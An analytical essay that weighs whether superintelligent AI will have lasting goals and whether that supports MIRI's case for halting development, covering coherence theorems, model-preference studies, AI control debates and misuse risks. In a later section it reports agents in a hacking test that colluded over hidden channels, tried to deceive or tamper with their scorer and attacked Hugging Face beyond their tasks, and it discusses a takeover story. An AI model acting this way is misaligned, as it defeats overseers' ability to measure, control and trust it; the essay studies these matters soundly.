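If AI systems have no lasting goals, the claim that training will produce the wrong ones is much weaker, and most of the inner alignment problem disappears. Developers would still be unable to read a model's internals or predict how it would behave in a new setting. They would also still face a version of the outer alignment problem, because a user can give an obedient system a badly chosen goal. MIRI thinks this is not the main danger at present, because developers are too far from being able to "make wishes". It would become the main danger if systems reliably did what people told them.

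The premise about resistance fails almost completely if an AI has no lasting goals. Such a system has nothing to lose from being retrained and no reason to collect resources for later. It might still avoid a shutdown that would interrupt its current task, as Hinton argues, but that reason ends with the task. Some kinds of goal would not restore the premise either. The research group AI Impacts argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that a large class of goals is deadly if the AI maximises utility, always picking whatever gets it the most of what it values. A system with milder or more changeable inclinations might not act so extremely.

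A superintelligence without goals would still be able to win a conflict with humanity, since it could design weapons and outthink armies, but it would have no reason of its own to fight. The danger would come from the people directing it or from an accident.

The argument that one failure would be final is weaker for a system without goals, but it still has some force. Bob's good conduct in the town is misleading because he has ambitions, and a system without any would not behave well just to pass a test. The package for the aliens would still be lost, because a system can fail in unfamiliar conditions without wanting anything. Whether people could recover would depend on how much the system controlled at the time, though it would not resist being switched off.

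If AI lacks coherent goals, MIRI's conclusion no longer follows from its premises. Someone could still reach it from the dangers of misuse or accident, but would have to argue that those dangers justify stopping development altogether. Piper's review in The Argument makes such an argument briefly. She is unsure whether anyone could make AI want what people want, and expects the leading laboratories to fall short of general superintelligence. She still thinks no company should be allowed to try, because the risks are not the company's to take.

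### Where MIRI's policy researchers expect disagreement

In Appendix B of their May 2025 research agenda, Barnett and Scher list twelve main assumptions that readers may reject, based on discussions with various stakeholders. They write on behalf of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, not MIRI as a whole. The list includes the difficulty of alignment but not whether AI will have goals.

| Assumption in Appendix B | If superintelligence has no coherent goals |
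|---|---|
| A halt is politically and technically feasible | Weakens: inspectors could still monitor chips, but governments might be less willing to agree |
| Other strategies carry major risks that are hard to reduce | Weakens: takeover no longer counts against them |
| Human-level AI and superintelligence are possible and powerful | Stands |
| Dangerous AI will arrive within decades and then improve quickly | Stands, for dangers other than takeover |
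| Alignment is hard, and misaligned AI could cause extinction | Fails as worded |
| Defensive technology will often be insufficient | Stands |
| The US government will come to take AI seriously | Stands |
| China will respond to American development | Stands |
| No one wins a race to superintelligence | Fails as argued, because the reason given is misalignment |
| AI could give one state a decisive advantage, though not easily | Stands |
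| Developing advanced AI could lead to conflict between states | Stands |
| The future will resemble the agenda's four scenarios | Stands |

The claim about goals does appear earlier in the agenda, as background labelled "Autonomy". Barnett and Scher expect competition to push companies into deploying systems that can pursue long-term goals with little human oversight. They may have left it out of Appendix B because they see it as part of the alignment problem. The omission makes the list awkward for a reader such as Boudry, who thinks AI will have no lasting goals to align, rather than that alignment is easy.

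Eight of the twelve assumptions stand, but that count understates the effect because the two that fail are central to Barnett and Scher's case for a halt. Their ratings of the alternatives are a better test. They compare a halt with a US government project to build superintelligence first, light regulation of private companies, and a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage each other's projects. They rate each for the risk of loss of control, misuse, war and "bad lock-in", such as a permanent authoritarian regime.

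Without the rating for loss of control, a halt still does at least as well as every alternative on the other three risks. It has the lowest risk of war, and it ties for the lowest risk of misuse (with the US project and the standoff) and of lock-in (with light regulation and the standoff). The ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgements, and a sceptic might score the options differently. They also acknowledge that a halt would be difficult to implement and would delay the benefits of AI. Those drawbacks count for more when AI takeover is not one of the risks weighed against them.

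### Objections from people who accept the goals

Someone can agree that superintelligence would have goals and still reject MIRI's conclusion. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal and security site Lawfare, Kraus (2025) does not object to describing an AI as "wanting" things in the sense that a chess engine wants to win. But he doubts that alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky and Soares think, that a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over, and that the world would stay passive until then.

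Kraus thinks the book relies too heavily on analogies when it discusses alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to building space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security, and compare training to evolution. But no engineer could pause evolution to check its progress and set it new tests. Kraus is optimistic mainly because people could use AI to speed up alignment research, with systems capable enough to have useful ideas and safe enough not to kill anyone.

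Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AI could help researchers see what is happening inside a model, but reply that seeing a problem is different from fixing it. They think that an AI able to solve alignment independently would be too dangerous to trust, and that people cannot tell which proposed solutions are right. But if people can't judge the solutions, a scientific consensus that superintelligence is safe would not be worth much either, which is a problem for their own position. The reply works only if researchers could learn to judge solutions during a long halt. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to believe this, since they do not consider alignment impossible, as Adler notes in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

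In the book's takeover story, an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus argues that people could stop it at each step, through better security at AI companies and laboratories or by having cheap AI models read everything it writes. There might also be billions of other capable AI agents by then, and many could oppose a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people would not know how to steer those agents either, so the agents might cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. They add in *A Closer Look at Before and After* that a plan for superintelligences to police each other would have to work the first time.

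Piper agrees with the book on this point. She compares people trying to contain a superintelligence to five-year-olds trying to trick their parents, and doubts that anyone would follow a perfect containment plan even if one existed. Her comparison is most convincing if the gap in ability is very large. Kraus's defences are more plausible against an AI that is only moderately superhuman, which could well come first.

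A takeover might also leave people alive. A commenter on the post *But why would the AI kill us?* thinks takeover is reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but puts the chance nearer 50% than 99%. The commenter guesses that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing people, and that keeping the Earth habitable might delay it by about a month. MIRI assumes that an indifferent AI would not accept even a small loss or delay. If the commenter is right, the 90% estimate is too high, though people would still lose control of their future.

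Kraus still finds the book's account of the years before superintelligence implausible. In its story, Sable's developers do no real safety testing, there is no meaningful regulation, and nobody suspects AI during a plague that lasts for years. Kraus expects visible harms such as job losses and scams to alarm the public and prompt governments to act, and developers to use each generation of AI to make the next one safer. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that humanity is not good at reacting to shocks. MIRI also warns that shutting AI down will become more expensive as the economy comes to depend on it, so clear evidence of danger might arrive when governments are less able to act on it.

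They also object that methods which work on weak systems may fail on the first one powerful enough to kill everyone. Kraus asks why there should be such a sharp division, given that AI might improve gradually. In the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a defender of the argument replies that even with gradual progress, developers must rely on lessons from systems that could not kill them when they build one that could. This is true, but it leaves open how likely those lessons are to fail. If each system differs only slightly from the last and is not hiding anything, the lessons might carry over well. But if a system is waiting for a chance to seize power, even a small increase in ability could change how it behaves.

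## Whether superhuman ability brings goals with it

MIRI considers goal-directed behaviour close to necessary for superintelligence, and most of its argument for a halt depends on this view. The best-known defence of the view is a short blog post, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (Soares, 2023). At the time, sceptics were asking when the people who had predicted goal-seeking AI would admit that chatbots did not seem to want much. Soares replied that he would expect chatbots to lack wants because they were bad at long projects.

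AI at the time struggled with large, novel engineering projects and with book series that needed a lot of foreshadowing. It also rarely behaved as though it wanted anything. Soares thinks these are "more-or-less the same fact". He would see a contradiction, or at least be extremely surprised, if an AI became good at long projects without behaving more as though it wanted things.

### Why a long project might require wanting

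Here, as in the book, "want" describes only behaviour. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples. But if a blender spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might say it had a goal, whatever was happening inside it.

Long projects in the real world run into surprises. A system that reliably finishes them must keep returning to the same target, because one that drifted towards a new target after each surprise would rarely finish anything. This is what Soares means by "wanting", and he admits that the connection between wanting and finishing long projects feels almost tautological to him. He also thinks a system can be partly goal-directed.

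Soares argued in an earlier comment that people couldn't avoid this by asking an AI for a complete plan and carrying it out themselves, because the plan would be too big to write. A complete plan for a project with thirty points where events could go one of two ways would need more than a billion branches. Some surprises also call for new thinking, so the planner would have to work out in advance what it would conclude from every possible result. In practice, something has to respond to events as they happen, and Soares thinks people would then have to align it.

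Soares also claims that a system that persistently pursues targets need not pursue the ones its developers trained it on, though he says he offers even less argument for this. Like MIRI in its comparison with evolution, he thinks the system would more likely end up with a "tangled web of correlates".

The goal premise depends more on this second claim than on the first, because it requires ends that nobody chose.

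### What a chess program shows

Stockfish is MIRI's standard example of persistence, and Soares makes the same point about chess programs in general.

*Chess bots do not have goals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that a chess program is persistent only within the game. It does not protest when its opponent makes an illegal move, and it does not look for more games to win. A commenter on Soares's post points out that the program would do nothing if a person turned the board over. A player who wanted to win would care about all of this, but the program does not respond because its training never rewarded it for responding.

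A MIRI employee who worked on *The Problem* replied that the chess example is meant only to counter two claims people often make to MIRI, that machines will never beat humans at thinking and that they will never stick to a goal for long. The employee agrees that chess programs are safe, but thinks this is because they can do so little. People could list every possible move and check that none of them kills anyone, which they could not do for a system that writes software or sends emails.

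Chess therefore shows that a machine without feelings can be extremely persistent, but not that a more general system would be equally persistent about the world outside its task. The LessWrong post predicts that a language model trained to play excellent chess would not come to want to win, because training would reward only good moves. But developers also train AI agents on work that involves files, networks and people, so an off switch might well fall within an agent's domain, though it is outside a chess program's.

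### Knowing how to get something without pursuing it

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, made the most important objection in the comments on Soares's post. Suppose a system is very good at answering the question "Which action would produce the most X?" for any X. It plans for profits if a user asks about profits, and plans to eradicate polio if the user asks about that. Christiano doubts that such a system wants either outcome. It may only be good at working out which actions lead to which outcomes, so the user can change what it plans for by asking a different question.

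Christiano thinks Soares's argument relies on two meanings of "want". Language models already suggest ways around obstacles when asked to achieve something, so they have wants by Soares's definition, which is based on persistence. But MIRI's argument for danger requires that people cannot control or test what the AI wants, and this does not follow from Soares's definition.

Another commenter, who largely agrees with Soares, accepts that an AI that wanted whatever its prompt specified would be very safe. The commenter says this would still count as wanting, and that people should settle whether long projects require wanting before they argue about control. This is a reasonable defence of the post's title, but it does not support the goal premise, because an AI that takes its aims from the prompt has a goal the user gave it.

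A larger system can also have a goal even if the model inside it has none. A developer might write a program that repeatedly asks a language model for the next step towards higher profits and then carries out the answer. The model only answers questions, but the combined system pursues profits and works around obstacles. The developer could still edit the program's goal, unless the combined system came to treat editing as an obstacle. One commenter expects developers to turn any question-answering system into an agent quickly, because customers prefer a system that does things for them.

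The length of the project may matter less than how developers reward the work. Another commenter imagines an AI working on a six-month project while a person reviews each hour of its work and rewards the actions that seem most helpful. The AI might learn to care only about the reviewer's approval that hour. Companies complete long projects in a similar way, with many employees trying to satisfy a manager this week rather than thinking about plans for the next decade. A defender of Soares replied that these employees do want something, but people who want a manager's approval this week have little reason to plot for years. The commenter concedes that an AI trained by the hour might perform worse than one trained on final results, and it is not clear how much worse.

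Christiano expects AI systems to become more likely to want things as they become more powerful, because a system that earns high reward in many different settings may come to want reward itself, or something that usually accompanies it. He disagrees with Soares about the cause, and he thinks each new model gives some evidence about whether this is happening.

That evidence is difficult to interpret. One critic tried to turn the dispute into a forecast. The critic gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI would write novels that blinded judges preferred, at least half the time, to a random novel from an American bookshop. The critic was also 85% confident that, if this happened, an AI about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. Others replied that nobody had said how to measure how tool-like an AI is, which was the point in dispute.

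A system could also have several wants that restrain one another. A later review of Soares's post suggests that an AI, like some people, might want to finish a long project but want even more to act with integrity. It would then persist until only dishonest ways to succeed remained. The reviewer thinks this is possible in principle but difficult to achieve.

### Weaker kinds of goal

Katja Grace of AI Impacts accepts that AI may push towards particular outcomes but doubts that it must do so as thoroughly as MIRI fears. She imagines a range of thermostats, of which only those near the extreme end would threaten other people. A simple one turns on the heating, and a better one also opens and closes the windows. The most extreme one upgrades the house, pays for research and builds a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

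Grace calls a system a "weak pseudo-agent" if it makes some outcome more likely but does not look for new ways to achieve it or try to make itself more consistent. For example, a household robot that follows a huge number of rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway, could tidy the house reliably without ever working out how to get better at tidying. An AI might also make strategic plans for a supermarket chain without considering whether to manipulate the whole population into shopping there.

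Grace also doubts that the market will favour the most goal-directed systems. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. If strongly goal-directed AI tends to cause damage, customers have a reason to buy less goal-directed systems, although they may overlook harm to other people.

The household robot only partly answers Soares, because it works when someone has anticipated the situations it will meet, and he is concerned with projects nobody can anticipate. Grace's supermarket planner is a better example, because it handles new situations but still considers only some of the ways to succeed. Neither Soares nor Grace shows how far a superhuman system would have to search for solutions before it began to consider dangerous ones. Grace also observes that humans are not very far along her range, yet already resemble maximisers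 enough to be alarming.

### What the coherence theorems prove

Some researchers expect weakly goal-directed systems to become more strongly goal-directed because inconsistency is costly. They appeal to results known as coherence theorems. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the most famous of these, which concerns choices between gambles. It has four conditions:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
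- **Transitivity:** an agent that prefers apples to bananas and bananas to pears also prefers apples to pears.
- **Continuity:** if one option is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
- **Independence:** mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, does not change which the agent prefers.

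If an agent's preferences meet all four conditions, a mathematician can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. For example, a gamble with an even chance of a utility of 10 or 0 has an expected utility of 5, so the agent would prefer a certain outcome with a utility of 6.

The theorem does not prove that a capable agent will meet the conditions. People usually argue that it will because an agent that violates them can lose money. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples. If it has an apple, it will pay a cent to swap it for a pear, another cent to swap the pear for a banana, and a third to get the apple back. It ends up with the fruit it started with and three cents less. An intelligent agent would presumably notice this and change its preferences.

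The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in 2023 that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid such losses. His objection is clearest for completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between holidays in Rome and Paris, and still has none when 50 euros is added to the Rome trip. This differs from exact indifference, because an exactly indifferent agent would take whichever trip came with the money.

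Such an agent might swap Rome plus 50 euros for Paris, then swap Paris for Rome without the money. It can avoid this loss by never choosing an option that it ranks below one it has already turned down. Under this rule it could still accept Paris, but would then refuse Rome without the 50 euros. It can follow the rule even though no single set of utilities represents its preferences.

Thornley's objection shows that an AI could have incomplete preferences without behaving foolishly, so intelligence alone does not guarantee a utility function. It does not show that advanced AI will have such preferences. AI Impacts adds that an inconsistent system might not become consistent by correcting itself. For example, an agent with circular preferences could notice a conflict in how it ranks two kinds of fruit, adjust its opinion of one of them, and still have circular preferences.

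Even a perfectly consistent agent need not be dangerous. Its utility function might concern only the next hour or be easy to satisfy completely. One commenter on Soares's post also points out that any sequence of behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that gives the highest value to doing exactly what the agent did. Predicting a takeover from a utility function requires knowing that the agent values some lasting state of the world and that control over people would help bring it about.

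### What training selects for

Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, argues that people expect AI to have goals because all the intelligent creatures they know are products of evolution. Natural selection acted on whole organisms, favoring those that survived and reproduced. AI training instead adjusts a model's parameters to improve its performance on tasks, and researchers choose designs and data that make models more useful. Neither process directly rewards an individual system for staying in existence.

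Drexler therefore expects "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role. He thinks AI could remain this way at any level of ability. Many copies of a system might share what they have learned without forming a single entity that tries to preserve itself. He compares AI to domestic animals, which people bred to be useful and pleasing, often making them less able to survive in the wild.

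He also argues that people misuse the idea that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power. In his view, the idea applies only if the AI acts on lasting goals, a condition many discussions omit. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, follows the philosopher Dmitri Gallow in separating the claim that power would be useful for many goals from the claim that superintelligent agents would actually pursue it. The author thinks the strength of both claims depends on which goals the agents are likely to have and how rational they are.

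Drexler's comparison with evolution is a good reply to anyone who assumes that an intelligent machine must have a survival instinct. It is weaker against Soares, whose argument requires only a system that keeps returning to a target. Such a system would still have the reason Hinton gives for avoiding shutdown, which is that its task is unfinished.

Drexler also accepts that AI can acquire goals in other ways. Language models learn from text written by people who value their lives and pursue power, and they can reproduce those patterns in contexts that prompt them. In a footnote he lists further routes, including commercial pressure on companies and reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for the results of its actions. He calls the resulting behaviour "contingent" because it depends on choices that developers could make differently. Developers already use reinforcement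 learning, so the goal premise could be true in practice even if Drexler is right that intelligence does not require goals.

Changing Lanes' *Book Review* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* disputes the book's chapter on this subject, "Learning to Want". In that chapter, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a self-driving taxi whose developers train it to map any city and plan a route, because fixed directions to the airport would work in only one city. They argue that this kind of flexibility involves wanting to reach the destination.

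The newsletter's reviewer sees no reason to believe this. The taxi finds a way around a closed road because its design produces that output from that input, just as a chess program's design makes it defend its queen. The reviewer thinks the book needs to show why solving general problems would create lasting goals that an AI would protect from change, and complains that the chapter spends only about 2,500 words on the question.

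The reviewer is right that finding a route to a goal is different from protecting that goal. But the reviewer treats wanting as something more than behaviour, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that it is.

### How consistent are the preferences of language models?

In the past two years, researchers have begun to test some of these claims on real models. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested whether language models have consistent preferences about the state of the world. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They then made 23 models choose which outcome they preferred from pairs of these descriptions. They asked each question in both orders, because a model might favour whichever option came first.

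The researchers next looked for circles in the models' choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a circle. For the largest models, the figure was below 1%. Larger models also tended to express firmer preferences.

They also fitted a utility function to each model's choices. They gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which allows for some randomness in the answers. The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is then

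P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If *x* has an average utility one point higher than *y* and each has a variance of 0.25, the model should choose *x* about 92% of the time. This formula predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models, and some of their other results support this. Larger models came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible outcomes. They also tended to value a situation by the outcomes it was likely to lead to. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

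These results are good evidence that a large model's answers are not random. They are weaker evidence of goals, because a model could prefer an outcome without trying to bring it about. Most of the answers concerned imaginary situations, and the models did not have to act on their preferences.

The models were also less consistent across different kinds of question. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but the researchers note that it may deny this preference if asked directly. They also found that GPT-4o discounted future money hyperbolically, as people often do. A hyperbolic discounter may prefer the larger of two distant payments but switch to the smaller one when it is about to arrive. The experiment did not test for such reversals, but they would be a failure of the consistency over time that a long campaign against humanity would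 require.

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which their own preferences had reversed, especially their strongest preferences. This bears on MIRI's claim that AI will resist changes to its goals, but the researchers say it does not show that present models actively resist such changes. Larger models also tended to be more opposed to gaining power through coercion, although some capable models were exceptions.

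The researchers found that different models' preferences became more similar as the models grew, and they suspect overlapping training data is the reason. This is compatible with Drexler's view that models absorb goal-directed patterns from human writing. If he is right, better training data might change those patterns. It is unclear whether the trend would continue in systems that learn mostly from the results of their own actions.

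When Changing Lanes republished its review in 2026, the reviewer added a note about newer behavioural evidence. According to the note, Anthropic asked models to grade transcripts. When it told them that a transcript's author would be punished for a bad grade, the models gave good grades about 74% of the time. When it told them that the author would be punished for a good grade, the figure fell to 3% for the same transcripts.

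The reviewer took this to mean that the models were choosing their actions based on the consequences they expected, and moved somewhat closer to the book's position. The models' task was to grade the transcripts, but they seem to have given more weight to protecting the author, which looks like a goal the user had not set. However, developers train models to avoid harming people, so the goal may have come from them. The models were also responding to a consequence that the instructions described, and nothing in the reviewer's account suggests that they would seek out authors to protect.

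### Do errors become more coherent as models improve?

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) studies this question by examining the mistakes models make. A model with a wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, while the failures of a "hot mess" should vary and serve no goal.

The researchers gave models the same question at least thirty times. If the correct answer is A, a model that chooses C every time has a consistent error, which statisticians call bias, while a model that chooses B, C and D on different attempts has an inconsistent error, or variance. The total error is the squared bias plus the variance, and the researchers define incoherence as the variance's share of that total. An incoherence of 0 means that all the error is consistent, and 1 means that all of it is inconsistent.

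The researchers tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models on programming and on questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became.

The researchers also compared different attempts at the same question, because harder questions usually take longer and difficulty might have explained this result. The longer attempts were still considerably more incoherent than the shorter ones, though similarly accurate.

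Larger models were not consistently more coherent. In the Qwen3 family, errors on easy questions became more coherent as the models grew, while errors on the hardest questions tended to become less coherent, though the researchers call that trend noisy. They also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers interpret this to mean that the models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it steadily over many steps.

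Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to fail through unpredictable accidents than through consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. This is some of the best evidence against the picture of AI as a relentless planner. However, their measure is a proportion, so it can rise even as a model becomes more reliable.

| Hypothetical model | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
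|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 6 | 4 | 10 | 40% |
| Large model | 1 | 3 | 4 | 75% |
| Large model, averaging four attempts | 1 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 43% |

In this example, the large model is more incoherent than the small one, although it makes smaller errors of both kinds. It would probably be better at completing a long project, the ability Soares connects with wanting. The last row reflects the researchers' finding that averaging several answers reduces variance in proportion to the number of answers and leaves bias unchanged. They doubt that this would help much when an AI acts in the world, because it usually cannot undo an action and try again. An AI could still compare several plans before acting, and the researchers expect other ways of correcting errors to reduce incoherence too.

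The experiments also measured failure at tasks with a known right answer, so a model that pursued a hidden goal by answering every question correctly would show no error. Soares would expect today's models to become erratic during long tasks, because he thinks they are bad at such tasks for the same reason they lack strong wants. A better test of his claim would be whether systems that succeed at long projects readily change direction when a user tells them to.

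Hägele and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence to persist. Only a tiny share of the ways a complex system could behave over time amount to pursuing a fixed objective. This is true, but developers do not choose systems at random. They work hard to make AI better at reaching objectives, and the theory does not establish how far that work will succeed.

The researchers believe their tasks rewarded what people intended, and they acknowledge this as a more specific limit. They worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent error would come to dominate as models improve, because a more capable model would pursue the wrong thing more accurately.

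### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

When OpenAI tested its agents' hacking skills in July 2026, some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

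The investigators concluded that the agents were trying to get a passing score. Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had been given tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test. The agents worked together on ways to deceive or tamper with the automated scorer, and the attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined it anyway.

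This is strong evidence of goal-directed behaviour in Soares's sense. The agents met an obstacle that should have ended the task and spent days looking for ways around it. Their behaviour also fits his claim that AI may pursue something close to what its developers intended but not identical to it, since OpenAI wanted to know whether the agents could complete the tasks and the agents pursued the score. Hägele and colleagues' warning about rewarding the wrong thing applies too, because hundreds of agents failed in similar ways.

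The incident is weaker evidence for the goal premise. The agents pursued a high score because OpenAI had given them a test to pass, and Wijk and colleagues do not conclude that the agents wanted power or survival for its own sake. Activity fell sharply as many of the agents' runs ended. A commenter on *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one investigator's personal account on Planned Obsolescence, suggests that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete the task, and that communicating and hiding information helped them do so. Hinton's argument about subgoals predicts this kind of behaviour.

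Some agents went beyond their own tasks by taking part in experiments that could have lost them a passing score but would give the group useful information. This might mean they had adopted the group's success as a goal, which nobody had asked them to do. But some of them already believed the scorer would fail them, so they may have been risking little.

The investigators' records also missed a small part of the activity, and they had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse much of the material. They studied one incident, in which OpenAI had asked its agents to hack and was using an internal model it described as highly persistent. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Most never took part in the main discussion, though many may not have known it existed. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

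A superintelligent system that cared only about its assigned task might be no more dangerous than a less capable one once the task was over. But it could do far more damage before then, and developers may give such systems tasks that last for years or have no clear end. A system with a task like that could have much the same reasons to resist interference as one with lasting goals of its own.

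## Dangers of superintelligence that require no goals in the AI

If superhuman systems did only what people told them, or acted without any consistent aim, nobody would have to fear an AI takeover for the AI's own purposes, but people could still do enormous harm with these systems. Scher and colleagues think these dangers might justify slowing or stopping AI development for decades, so people who are unconcerned about misalignment may still support a halt. But Scher and colleagues judge that humanity "can probably survive" these dangers, and they consider a takeover harder to reverse.

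Survival is a low standard, because a dictatorship that nobody could remove might leave everyone alive. Under the more useful test in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people have permanently lost power if they can no longer influence the decisions that matter and have no realistic way to regain that influence. A city council that lets AI run the traffic lights has lost very little if it can take the job back next year.

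Whether a danger calls for a halt also depends on whether other measures would reduce it. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They also accept that bans are not usually the best way to handle dangerous technologies, but make an exception for superintelligence because they think it is uniquely dangerous. Much of their case for that rests on the fear of takeover, so someone who rejects the premise that AI will have goals needs another reason to make the exception.

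### MIRI's ratings of four responses

Barnett and Scher rated a halt, a US government race, light regulation and mutual threats of sabotage, and their ratings show that reducing one danger can increase another.

| Response | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
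| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

"Misuse" here includes careless as well as malicious use. Even without the loss-of-control ratings, each alternative that does as well as a halt on one danger does worse on another. A US project keeps AI away from terrorists by giving a single government control of it, which raises the risks of war and dictatorship. Leaving AI to many companies spreads that control but makes it easier for terrorists to get a dangerous model. This conflict between remedies is a better argument for a halt than any single danger, because nobody has to decide who may hold the systems if they are never built.

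The ratings leave out gradual disempowerment. If obedient machines slowly made people irrelevant, that would not count as loss of control, a term Barnett and Scher reserve for AI that pursues goals. It might count as lock-in, which covers any harmful conditions that the world cannot escape. A halt gets its worst rating on lock-in.

### Biological and cyber attacks

For AI to help with a biological attack, developers would first have to build a model that can explain how to make a dangerous pathogen. Someone who wanted to kill people would then have to get access to the model. They would also have to persuade it to help, unless it was perfectly obedient, and then produce and release the pathogen before anyone intervened.

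People who want to misuse a very capable model may have little trouble getting access to one. Barnett and Scher expect that, without more regulation, companies will release very capable models openly, so that anyone can download them. A company cannot recall a model once people have copied it. Scher and colleagues point out that even when a company keeps a model private and trains it to refuse dangerous requests, users can often get around the refusals with carefully worded prompts.

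The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 give some idea of the cyberattacks AI can already carry out. Their motives matter a great deal to the goal premise, but a criminal using such agents would care only about their ability. Few criminals could currently run as many agents as OpenAI did or use a company's internal model. The incident is no guide to biological attacks, which also require materials, equipment and laboratory work.

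MIRI's judgement that humanity would survive is most convincing for these dangers. Companies and governments can rebuild computer systems after a cyberattack. An engineered pandemic could kill a large part of the population, but the survivors would still be able to run their own affairs. The exceptions are a pathogen that kills everyone and a series of attacks that come too quickly for people to recover between them, and a superhuman system might make either more likely.

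Developers can reduce these dangers without a halt by keeping their most capable models private, guarding them against theft and checking who uses them. Barnett and Scher's ratings suggest that such tight control would work about as well as a halt, since they rate the risk of misuse as low under a US project.

They are less hopeful about "defensive acceleration", which means investing heavily in protective technology, because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against. This is a good reason not to rely on defence alone, but it is not a reason against keeping the models away from attackers.

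Controlling access to dangerous models becomes harder as training becomes cheaper. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, a training run that costs $1 billion today will cost about $4 million in five years, even if chip prices stay the same. A government that wanted to keep dangerous models from terrorists might eventually need limits on chips and research much like those in MIRI's treaty. But the purpose of those limits would be to prevent others from catching up, and the government could continue its own development.

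### Accidents with erratic systems

An AI without consistent aims might cause harm that Hägele and colleagues compare to industrial accidents. For example, a company might put an AI in charge of a chemical plant because the AI has performed well for months. When an unusual fault occurs, the AI might take a series of actions that serve no purpose, faster than the staff can follow, and the damage could spread to whatever depends on the plant.

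How far the damage spreads depends on whether many copies of the system fail together. Suppose 1,000 copies of a model each manage a power grid, and each copy has a 1% chance per year of making a serious mistake that shuts down its grid. If the mistakes are independent, about ten grids fail in a typical year, and regions that still have power can help the rest. If the copies instead share one flaw, there might be a 1% chance per year that all 1,000 grids fail at once. Both cases average ten failures a year, but losing every grid at once could bring down a civilisation.

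The inconsistent errors that Hägele and colleagues measured look more like independent mistakes, which is somewhat reassuring. But copies of a model that depend on one another might still fail together, because one copy's mistake could put the others in an unusual situation.

Most accidents would not be permanent, since an erratic system would not try to stop people from switching it off. The worst exceptions would involve systems that control nuclear weapons or handle dangerous pathogens, where one mistake could kill millions before anyone reacted. Governments could forbid such uses without stopping AI development. Elsewhere, companies can install backups, limit what each system controls and keep staff who know how to take over. Hägele and colleagues also think their results make it more important to study how developers specify and reward tasks. A halt seems excessive for accidents alone,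 unless competition makes companies abandon these precautions.

Several dangers that society could survive separately might still be fatal in combination. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which manipulation, security failures, surveillance, economic disruption and lost rights slowly weaken society, until an event that a healthier society could have absorbed leads to irreversible collapse. Scher and colleagues' judgement about survival does not directly address this possibility. However, governments would have many chances to intervene in such a scenario, because reducing any one harm would help society cope with the others.

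### War between states that fear falling behind

Superintelligence could give a state new weapons or a way to disable an enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy could use them. A rival that expected this would have a reason to attack while it still could.

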